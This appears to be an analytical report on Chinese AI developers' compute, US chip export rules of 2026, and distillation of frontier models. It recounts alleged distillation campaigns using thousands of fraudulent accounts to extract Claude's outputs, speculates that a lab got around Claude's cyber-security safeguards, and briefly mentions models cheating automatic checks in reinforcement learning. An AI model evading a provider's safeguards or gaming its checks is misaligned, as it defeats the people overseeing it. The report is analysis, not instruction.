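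Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its newest system links up to 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed, while data in Huawei's system may have to cross several shared and congested connections. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but both chips move data to and from memory at the same rate per dollar. Generating an answer depends heavily on memory speed, so Ascend chips may be more competitive for serving users than for training.

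DeepSeek's experience also suggests that training models on Huawei's chips is harder than running them. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek was still using Western chips for most of its service to users.

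There have been signs of progress since then. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, says DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some training as well as for serving users (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If it is true, Chinese chips can handle a very large training run from start to finish, though the run may take a lot of time and electricity.

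### Horinger and Colossus 2

A training run works best on chips that are close together, so the size of a country's largest data centres matters as well as its total compute. One of China's largest is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the site's capacity from satellite photographs.

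Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units outside each building and worked out how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips. Three seemed to be running, judging by signs such as the blurred colours of moving fans. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

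Horinger's estimated capacity is about 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest for AI. At the top of the estimate's interval, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

In absolute terms, 81,000 H100-equivalents is still a lot of compute. Epoch AI lists a Google site with about 80,000 as the world's largest in August 2024. Horinger reached that size in August 2026, so by this measure China was about two years behind.

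An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, Horinger could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, roughly six times the speculative estimate for o1. If the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since o1, a run in autumn 2026 would need about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take Horinger about a year and Colossus 2 less than a month. Horinger would probably take longer than this, because Huawei's software is less mature.

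CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* was more optimistic about China's position. It argued that China didn't need as many chips as the United States, only enough for a leading training run. It used xAI's cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis as a benchmark and said China might keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It also warned that a frontier run might need millions of chips by 2030.

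The basic point is sound, since a frontier run need not fill the world's largest data centre. But the required scale has risen quickly. All the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026, gathered in one place, would equal about 690,000 H100s, or three-fifths of Colossus 2. Horinger had about 11% of those chips. China could therefore support a much larger run than it does now, but only if other users gave up their chips.

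The gap between Horinger and the world's largest site will probably grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028 and will have cost about $13.3 billion by then. That is a 1.7-fold increase in capacity in about 18 months. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months, and at that pace it would grow almost sixfold in the same period. The largest site would then have nearly 50 times Horinger's capacity, compared with 14 times now. Horinger could grow faster, since one unconfirmed report mentions a second phase with up to 50 buildings.

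### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese developers use chips from other companies as well as Huawei. A researcher quoted by EconoTimes estimates that AI computing capacity inside China is split roughly equally among Chinese-made chips, legally imported foreign chips, and smuggled foreign chips. The estimate for smuggled chips is particularly uncertain.

Customs data provide some of the evidence for smuggling. Malaysia's exports of servers to China rose by several billion dollars after the United States barred direct exports of advanced chips, and the servers were so expensive that they were almost certainly for AI. Smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025. Tighter enforcement could explain the fall, but smugglers may also have become better at hiding their shipments. Prices for controlled chips have risen inside China, which suggests that the chips are harder to get.

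Renting chips abroad became at least as important. A Chinese company can send its data to a foreign data centre, train a model there on Nvidia chips and download the result. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the *South China Morning Post*, puts this remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's entire output for that year. A company called Speedmatrix, for example, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia, according to a *New York Times* report mentioned in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

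This variety of sources helps explain why strong Chinese models kept appearing despite the export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that such controls affect an entire AI industry more than single training runs. A company can usually find enough chips for one important model, but a whole industry has much more trouble finding enough for experiments, several generations of models and millions of users.

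### Adding up the followers' compute

Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910Bs by the end of March 2026. If a 910B is worth about a third of an H100, these chips total about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. Later deliveries and chips from other Chinese designers bring the total to roughly 1 million. If Chinese-made chips are a third of the capacity inside China, that capacity is about 3 million H100-equivalents. Capacity rented abroad adds about another million, for a total of roughly 4 million.

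That total could easily be wrong by half in either direction, but it is consistent with other figures. The same researcher estimates that China has 10% of the world's AI computing and the United States has 70%. If China's 3 million is 10%, the world has 30 million and the United States 21 million, which is plausible given that Nvidia is producing 23 million in 2026 alone.

The comparison with one frontier developer assumes that it uses between a tenth and a fifth of American capacity, or 2.1 to 4.2 million H100-equivalents. Google, which designs its own chips, may well have more. Chinese companies use many of their chips for purposes such as recommending videos and products, so the table includes a row in which only half of their capacity goes to general-purpose models.

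| Group | Estimated compute | Relative to one frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax and Z.ai | Spending in 2025 | Less than 0.1 (Anthropic) |
| MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, if all are of similar size | Spending in 2025 | Less than 0.2 (Anthropic) |
| All AI chips inside China | 3 million H100-equivalents | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| The same, plus rented chips abroad | 4 million | 1 to 1.9 |
| Half of that total | 2 million | 0.5 to 1 |

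China's developers together have somewhere between 50% and about 100% of the compute of one frontier developer. The start-ups that make the best-known open-weight models have only a small part of the Chinese total, and most of the rest probably belongs to large companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

The answer changes if the sum includes every non-frontier developer, because Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX would probably take the total well above that of any single frontier developer. However, the owner of a data centre isn't always its user. Epoch AI names Anthropic as the user of SpaceX's Colossus 1, and Amazon's New Carlisle site also serves Anthropic. Counting these sites in the non-frontier total would include compute that a frontier developer is using.

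No single training run could use this entire total. The largest known Chinese sites each hold about 2% of the 4 million, and the rest is spread over many buildings and several countries, so any joint run would have to link computers at different sites. Much of the equipment is also incompatible. Software written for Nvidia's chips needs substantial reworking to run on Huawei's, and a run that mixed the two would have to wait for the slower chips or give them less work.

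Rivals also duplicate one another's work. Suppose ten developers each have a tenth of a leader's compute and, like the leader, each uses 70% of it for experiments. Together they use as much compute for experiments as the leader does, but many will test the same ideas, while the leader needs to test each idea only once. Publishing all their results could avoid much of this duplication, but it wouldn't give any developer a larger final training run. Few companies would stop serving their customers to help a competitor train its model.

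### The restrictions of November 2026

American policy on chips changed direction several times in 2026. In January, the Commerce Department began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100, case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). At the end of May, the bureau stressed that the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences to obtain advanced chips (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Renting chips from a foreign owner remained the obvious alternative to buying them.

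The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule aimed at that alternative, took effect on 19 November. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

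The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, that many H100s would take about five months to do the training that went into DeepSeek-R1. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit simply by dividing a large cluster between neighbouring buildings.

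The bureau will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Several reports of slower development appeared within days. They differ in how directly they come from the companies.

| Company | Reported effect | Origin of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Delay to its next model and slower development | Tencent's own statement, relayed by EconoTimes |
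| Alibaba | Slower cloud growth until 2028, and Chinese chips for training its next model | Alibaba's own statements, relayed by EconoTimes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 late, with release possibly in 2027 | Unnamed people, cited by The Business Times |
| Moonshot | A year or more between major releases instead of six months, if it loses all overseas computing | Unnamed people, cited by The Business Times |

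The Business Times gave the most detail about Z.ai, which had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The company then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. One of the newspaper's sources partly blamed the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately comment.

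On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4. The company started from a 750-billion-parameter model it already had, and says that changes to the design let GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Even if that is right, building on a model of this size looks like a response to scarce compute, since training a 3-trillion-parameter model on the same amount of text, with the same share of parameters active, would take about four times as much compute.

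The sources for Moonshot's warning described what would happen if the company lost all its overseas computing, and the licensing rule may not go that far. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so on its usual schedule another major model would be due around January 2027. Whether that model arrives on time will be an early test of the warning.

A longer interval between releases would increase the measured lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose a developer's models are three months behind on the day of release. With six months between releases, the lag rises from three months to nine before the next model arrives, and averages six. With twelve months between them, it rises to fifteen and averages nine. Releases from other developers would reduce this effect for the group as a whole.

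The restrictions are hard to treat as a natural experiment, in which an outside event cuts off something the followers depend on and shows how much it mattered, because too much changed at once. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, notes that Washington and the American labs moved in the same month to block smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' outputs for training (distillation). Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months, from between three and six. If it does, the change alone won't show how much was due to the chip rule and how much to the measures against distillation.

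Z.ai's plan for a November release had gone wrong before the chip rule could have had much effect, so distillation safeguards or ordinary technical trouble are more likely causes. Data centres with Chinese customers still had almost three months to apply for licences, so most of those customers could have kept access through the end of November. EconoTimes dates Tencent's statement only to November, so the statement may predate the rule. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later, while Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. This is consistent with a loss of Chinese customers, but one price over a few weeks is weak evidence.

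A better test will compare developers that the two kinds of restriction affect differently. Mistral faces the American labs' safeguards against distillation but not the chip rule, because it is based in France. DeepSeek faces both, but it may depend less on rented Nvidia chips because it has more experience with Huawei's. If Chinese developers that rely heavily on chips rented abroad fall behind in 2027 but Mistral and DeepSeek do not, the chip rule is the more likely cause. If all of them fall behind, the safeguards against distillation probably mattered more.

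The lag formula gives rough estimates, assuming compute grows fivefold and efficiency tenfold a year. If Chinese developers lost a quarter of their compute (1 million of 4 million H100-equivalents), they would fall back by slightly less than a month as a group. A company that lost three-quarters of its compute would fall back by more than four months. Both figures are probably too low, because rented Nvidia chips are more useful for training than their raw speed suggests, and because the restrictions also stop followers from renting more in later years.

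### Whether the curbs speed up China's own chipmaking

Export controls also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips. Alibaba, for example, plans to train its next model on them. Experts quoted in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (AFP, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026) expect the tighter rules to reduce access to chips in the short term and increase Beijing's incentive to develop its own advanced chips.

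The argument is strongest for software. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI developers keep pushing it to its limits and reporting what goes wrong. Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei if they had to train on its chips. They have good reason to use scarce hardware efficiently, and they may be more willing than American labs to share details of their models with a chipmaker. The failed R2 run shows how far Huawei had to go, but its engineers could also learn from it.

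More demand will do less to increase the supply of chips. Chinese factories already can't make enough HBM to meet demand, so extra customers won't immediately lead to more chips. Huawei must also wait for better manufacturing equipment, and Epoch AI doesn't expect domestic replacements for the most advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking layers of processor circuits, but its Ascend chips won't use this method until 2030. Nvidia is due to ship stacked chips in 2028.

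In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so Chinese developers would still be behind in compute. But it is roughly 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, and enough to equip several sites the size of Colossus 2 each year without American chips.

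## Experiments and records on copying frontier models

A developer that can't get enough chips can still use distillation, which means paying for access to a stronger company's model and training its own model on the answers. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, therefore calls distillation a shortcut to more compute. The frontier developer has already done the expensive training, and its customers pay only for answers. How much this helps depends on how much of the stronger model's ability the weaker developer can recover from those answers.

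### How distillation works

The follower starts by collecting prompts, such as programming problems or science questions. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. It then filters the answers, for example by running each program and discarding those that fail, and fine-tunes its own model, the student, to predict the text it kept, one token at a time. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that good prompts are often the hardest part to get.

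Public training datasets have come to include much more text per prompt. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* compares several well-known ones. Stanford Alpaca, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 8,000 per prompt. Most of the added text is written-out reasoning, which is what followers want most. OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation.

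Strictly speaking, training on a teacher's text is only a weak form of distillation. At each step a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. In the original technique, the student learns from all these probabilities by minimising

−Σ p(v) ln q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A student that sees only text minimises −ln q(w), where w is the one token the teacher happened to pick.

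Suppose the teacher gives "large" a probability of 60%, "big" 30% and "huge" 10%. A student trained on the full probabilities learns all three numbers and that every other word is wrong, while a student trained on the teacher's text learns only that the teacher wrote "large". Averaged over many samples, the two methods push the student in the same direction, but the same passage almost never comes up often enough to average over, so a student trained on text needs far more of it.

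Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Companies that serve closed models don't release these full probabilities, so outsiders have only the models' text to train on. Non-frontier developers can therefore copy one another's open-weight models more thoroughly than they can copy closed models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### What the experiments found

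In the best-known experiment, DeepSeek fine-tuned four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 examples produced with its own model, DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI collected the results on the AIME and MATH mathematics problem sets and on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
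| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model gets 86% of its teacher R1's score on MATH, but only 47% of R1's score on GPQA. The GPQA figure overstates its performance, because random guessing on the four-choice questions would score 25%. Counting only points above that baseline, the smallest student gets about a fifth of R1's GPQA score and the largest about four-fifths. Mathematical routines seem to fit into a small model much better than scientific knowledge does.

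The copying itself took very little compute. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples came to 4 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, generating that much text with R1 takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the 32-billion-parameter student on it once takes about 8 × 10²⁰. The total is less than a three-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1. That leaves out the compute used for discarded answers and, more importantly, for pre-training Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already done.

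A fairer measure of distillation is how much pre-training a developer would need to reach the same score without it. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced this amount several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Since the same student models produced such different results, a single benchmark is a poor basis for judging distillation. According to a note in Epoch AI's article, the students were trained on R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text, which is the method available to outsiders.

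Evidence on broader abilities is more limited. The Allen Institute's fully open Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation but also improved other parts of the process, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects that generating the model's synthetic data took millions of GPU-hours.

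OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, also suggest a several-fold saving. They probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall. OpenAI can train them on the full output probabilities of its larger models, so a competitor without those probabilities should expect a smaller saving.

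Human preferences are a poor test of whether one model has copied another's capabilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the resulting models as competitive with ChatGPT, but the models had mostly learned its style. In tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover well.

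Student models now start from far stronger base models than in 2023, and they learn from long, checked chains of reasoning instead of short replies. The old result still explains why the White House could write, in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only seem comparable on chosen benchmarks.

Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes that claim with a private test. The test has ten scenarios built on unpublished software flaws that Lebovic's team had found, including one that allowed account takeovers at a large American bank. A model succeeds only if it finds and exploits the flaw. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which critics say Z.ai distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, also an alleged copy, regularly outperformed Opus 4.6 too.

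Ten scenarios in one field can't establish general parity, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1's skill in this field may also be due to something other than Claude. Still, the test is hard to reconcile with the view that a distilled model is always weaker than its teacher. Training the same large model with and without a frontier model's outputs, then comparing the two versions on a wide range of private tests, would settle how well distillation generalises, but nobody has yet published such an experiment.

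### What the frontier developers have recorded

The companies that could have run that experiment are accused of distilling in secret. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

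In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to American senators (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

The counts are easier to judge as tokens. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives the last column.

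| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What they focused on | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Not broken down in the reports of the letter | 290–720 billion |

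Epoch AI uses a more cautious figure of 100 billion tokens for MiniMax, which would cost only $2.5 million even at $25 per million tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable, so MiniMax and Alibaba could have taken enough to matter.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment and usage patterns, and details in the requests that matched particular employees. The case against MiniMax is the most detailed because Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

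Other frontier developers have made similar complaints. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a February memo to Congress, which Mahmood cites in testimony to a House committee. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

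The American government has repeated and extended these accusations. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the April memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, which described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cyber security agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

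### Access and benefit

These records, which outsiders have seen only in summary, are good evidence that Chinese companies gained access to frontier models but much weaker evidence that they benefited from it. The great effort the companies made to get the data suggests that they found it useful, as does MiniMax's quick switch to the newer Claude. Neither fact shows how many benchmark points the data added or how many months of development it saved.

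According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies' advisory alleges that a distillation campaign running since late 2024 contributed to the training of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. But the listed targets include Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which all came out after R1's release in January 2025. Of the models SecureWorld lists, only versions of GPT-4 came out early enough to help, so most of the list is irrelevant to R1 and V3, though DeepSeek may well have distilled GPT-4.

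Lambert thinks the 150,000 exchanges with Claude had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. At his upper estimate of their token count, they would nearly equal the 4 billion tokens used to train the Qwen students, so their volume alone doesn't rule out an effect. However, DeepSeek split them among several purposes, and he suspects they came from a small team.

Models' writing can also give clues about where their training data came from. Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's reasoning. Analysts have also compared which words each model overuses, and one comparison suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight these clues deserve.

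None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and none of the six companies in the September advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

An exception came in July, after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, adding sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

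The real interval was probably longer. Artificial Analysis already had a score for Fable 5 in June, and SemiAnalysis's estimate of the delay before its release implies the second week of that month. Five weeks is still too short to pre-train a large model but might be long enough to add some data near the end of post-training. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Xian's reply doesn't address Moonshot's alleged use of earlier Claude models, for which there was plenty of time.

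China's government has answered more fully. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce argues in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lack evidence and apply a double standard, since American companies also distil Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice, as Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

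The point about American companies is at least partly right. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot publishes the model's weights. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's outputs, some of what Kimi learned from them may have reached Thinking Machines this way, without anyone there using Claude.

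### Reinforcement learning and the market in training tasks

Lambert mainly objects that the emphasis on distillation overlooks reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning requires an environment consisting of a task, the software in which to attempt it, and an automatic check of the result. The model must also learn largely from its own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's answers can't replace them.

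Distillation does help a model get started with reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts and tries each problem 16 times. It will succeed at least once on only 1.6% of problems, so it has almost nothing to learn from. If training on a teacher's answers raises its success rate to 5% per attempt, it will succeed at least once on 56% of problems, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further.

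*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that even this help is optional. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a base model using only reinforcement learning, without any reasoning examples. This worked, though less efficiently and with some odd results. A developer can also have its model attempt each problem many times, then train it on the best attempts. The researcher thinks the harder problems are building varied environments and stopping the model from cheating the checks, and that a teacher model's answers solve neither.

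Zyphra distils other companies' models, so the researcher has practical experience but also some reason to play down the benefit. The claim about reasoning without a teacher also needs qualifying, because a base model trained on recent web pages will have seen plenty of the AI-written reasoning now online.

Followers can also buy environments at a discount in the resale market that Lambert describes. He compares its economics to those of chip factories, where the first customers for a new process pay the most. Buying resold environments lets followers benefit from frontier labs' spending without using a frontier model, but they have to wait for the discount.

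American labs also pay data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. The Zyphra researcher sees no reason why Chinese developers couldn't hire experts at home, and thinks they distil because it is much cheaper.

The two routes overlap more than Lambert's contrast suggests. Anthropic says that distillers also use Claude to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. A frontier model can therefore supply tasks and grades as well as answers. Lambert replies that this kind of grading is messy, that the recorded numbers were small, and that using the strongest models for it would cost too much. His reply is plausible for DeepSeek but harder to apply to Alibaba.

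He also points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The OpenThoughts and Olmo teams struggled to improve their datasets by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model worked better. Overall, he thinks distillation matters less than it did, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

### Copying methods and hiring researchers

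A follower can also copy a method without any of the original model's outputs. In the clearest case, an academic team came close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months. The team knew the outline of its design but not the exact architecture, the training objective or the tricks that made training work. Google DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their program, RoseTTAFold.

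RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. The missing details probably explain much of that gap, though the academics also used only about half as much compute.

Reasoning models spread even faster, although OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and published little about its method. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. DeepSeek's R1 may not be an independent reproduction, because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning. The version of R1 that learned without reasoning examples is better evidence that DeepSeek had a working method of its own.

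Researchers who change jobs can take detailed knowledge of a method with them, including what failed. Some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, for example. But researchers also move to the leading labs, particularly from universities, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Economists find that companies benefit from their competitors' research. In one study, a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%. Epoch AI doubts that effects of this size could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

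### Passing the teacher, and losing it

A student model trained only to imitate can't overtake its teacher, because its training rewards it for giving the teacher's answers, mistakes included. Filtering those answers loosens this limit slightly. If the teacher solves a problem in 60% of attempts and the developer keeps only the correct solutions, the student may learn to solve it more reliably than the teacher does, but it still learns nothing about problems the teacher never solves.

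Student models that surpass their teachers do so by adding something beyond copying, usually reinforcement learning. Lambert gives an example from Anthropic, where a Claude Sonnet model was for a time better than the larger Opus model that had helped train it. GLM-5.1 may also have surpassed its teacher. In both cases, the frontier soon advanced. To surpass the current frontier and not just an older teacher, a developer needs its own experiments and the compute to run them.

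Frontier developers are trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic has built systems that look for repetitive, coordinated requests, shares what it finds with other labs and cloud companies, and checks certain kinds of account more strictly. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The September advisory recommends quietly giving suspected distillers poorer answers. The Next Web objects that innocent customers would sometimes get these answers too, with no way of knowing.

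Lambert thinks that blocking distillation completely is almost impossible. When Anthropic closes one account, resellers open another, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The leading labs could keep their best models for themselves or selected customers, but they would give up revenue, and he doesn't expect any of them to stop selling access to outside programmers. The unnamed source's claim that safeguards partly caused the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is a first sign that partial measures may have some effect.

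Estimates of the damage from a complete cut-off vary. A follower that lost a threefold saving in compute would fall about three and a half months further behind, according to the lag formula. The Zyphra researcher expects much less harm. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would be worst for independent start-ups, because large companies such as ByteDance have valuable data of their own.

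The loss would also depend on whether a developer has a stronger open-weight model to learn from. Amazon or Mistral could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger than their own models, and use its full output probabilities. Moonshot has no better open-weight model to learn from, so it would lose the most, and developers who learn from Moonshot's models would be affected later.

Cyber security offers the closest thing to a test of whether withholding a model's answers stops other developers from matching its skills. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about attacking computer systems, so other developers can't easily collect Claude's answers to them. The Decoder suggests this may be why Kimi K3 was weak on cyber tests, yet its successor matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks about three months later. Moonshot may have found a way around the safeguards, or its model's general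 coding skill may have carried over. If Moonshot instead trained the skill itself, withholding Claude's answers delayed the company by months at most.

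## How Chinese developers built their models

Developers can't learn from a frontier model's answers how to design a network with a trillion parameters, or how to keep its training from failing halfway. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai describe their own solutions to these problems in the technical reports they publish with their models' weights. The reports are the best public evidence of what the three companies can do on their own, although each company chooses what to include.

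### Large models that compute like small ones

The main models of all three companies use a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary neural network uses all its parameters to process each token. Most layers of a mixture-of-experts model instead contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the router typically picks six experts out of 384, and one more expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, according to DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

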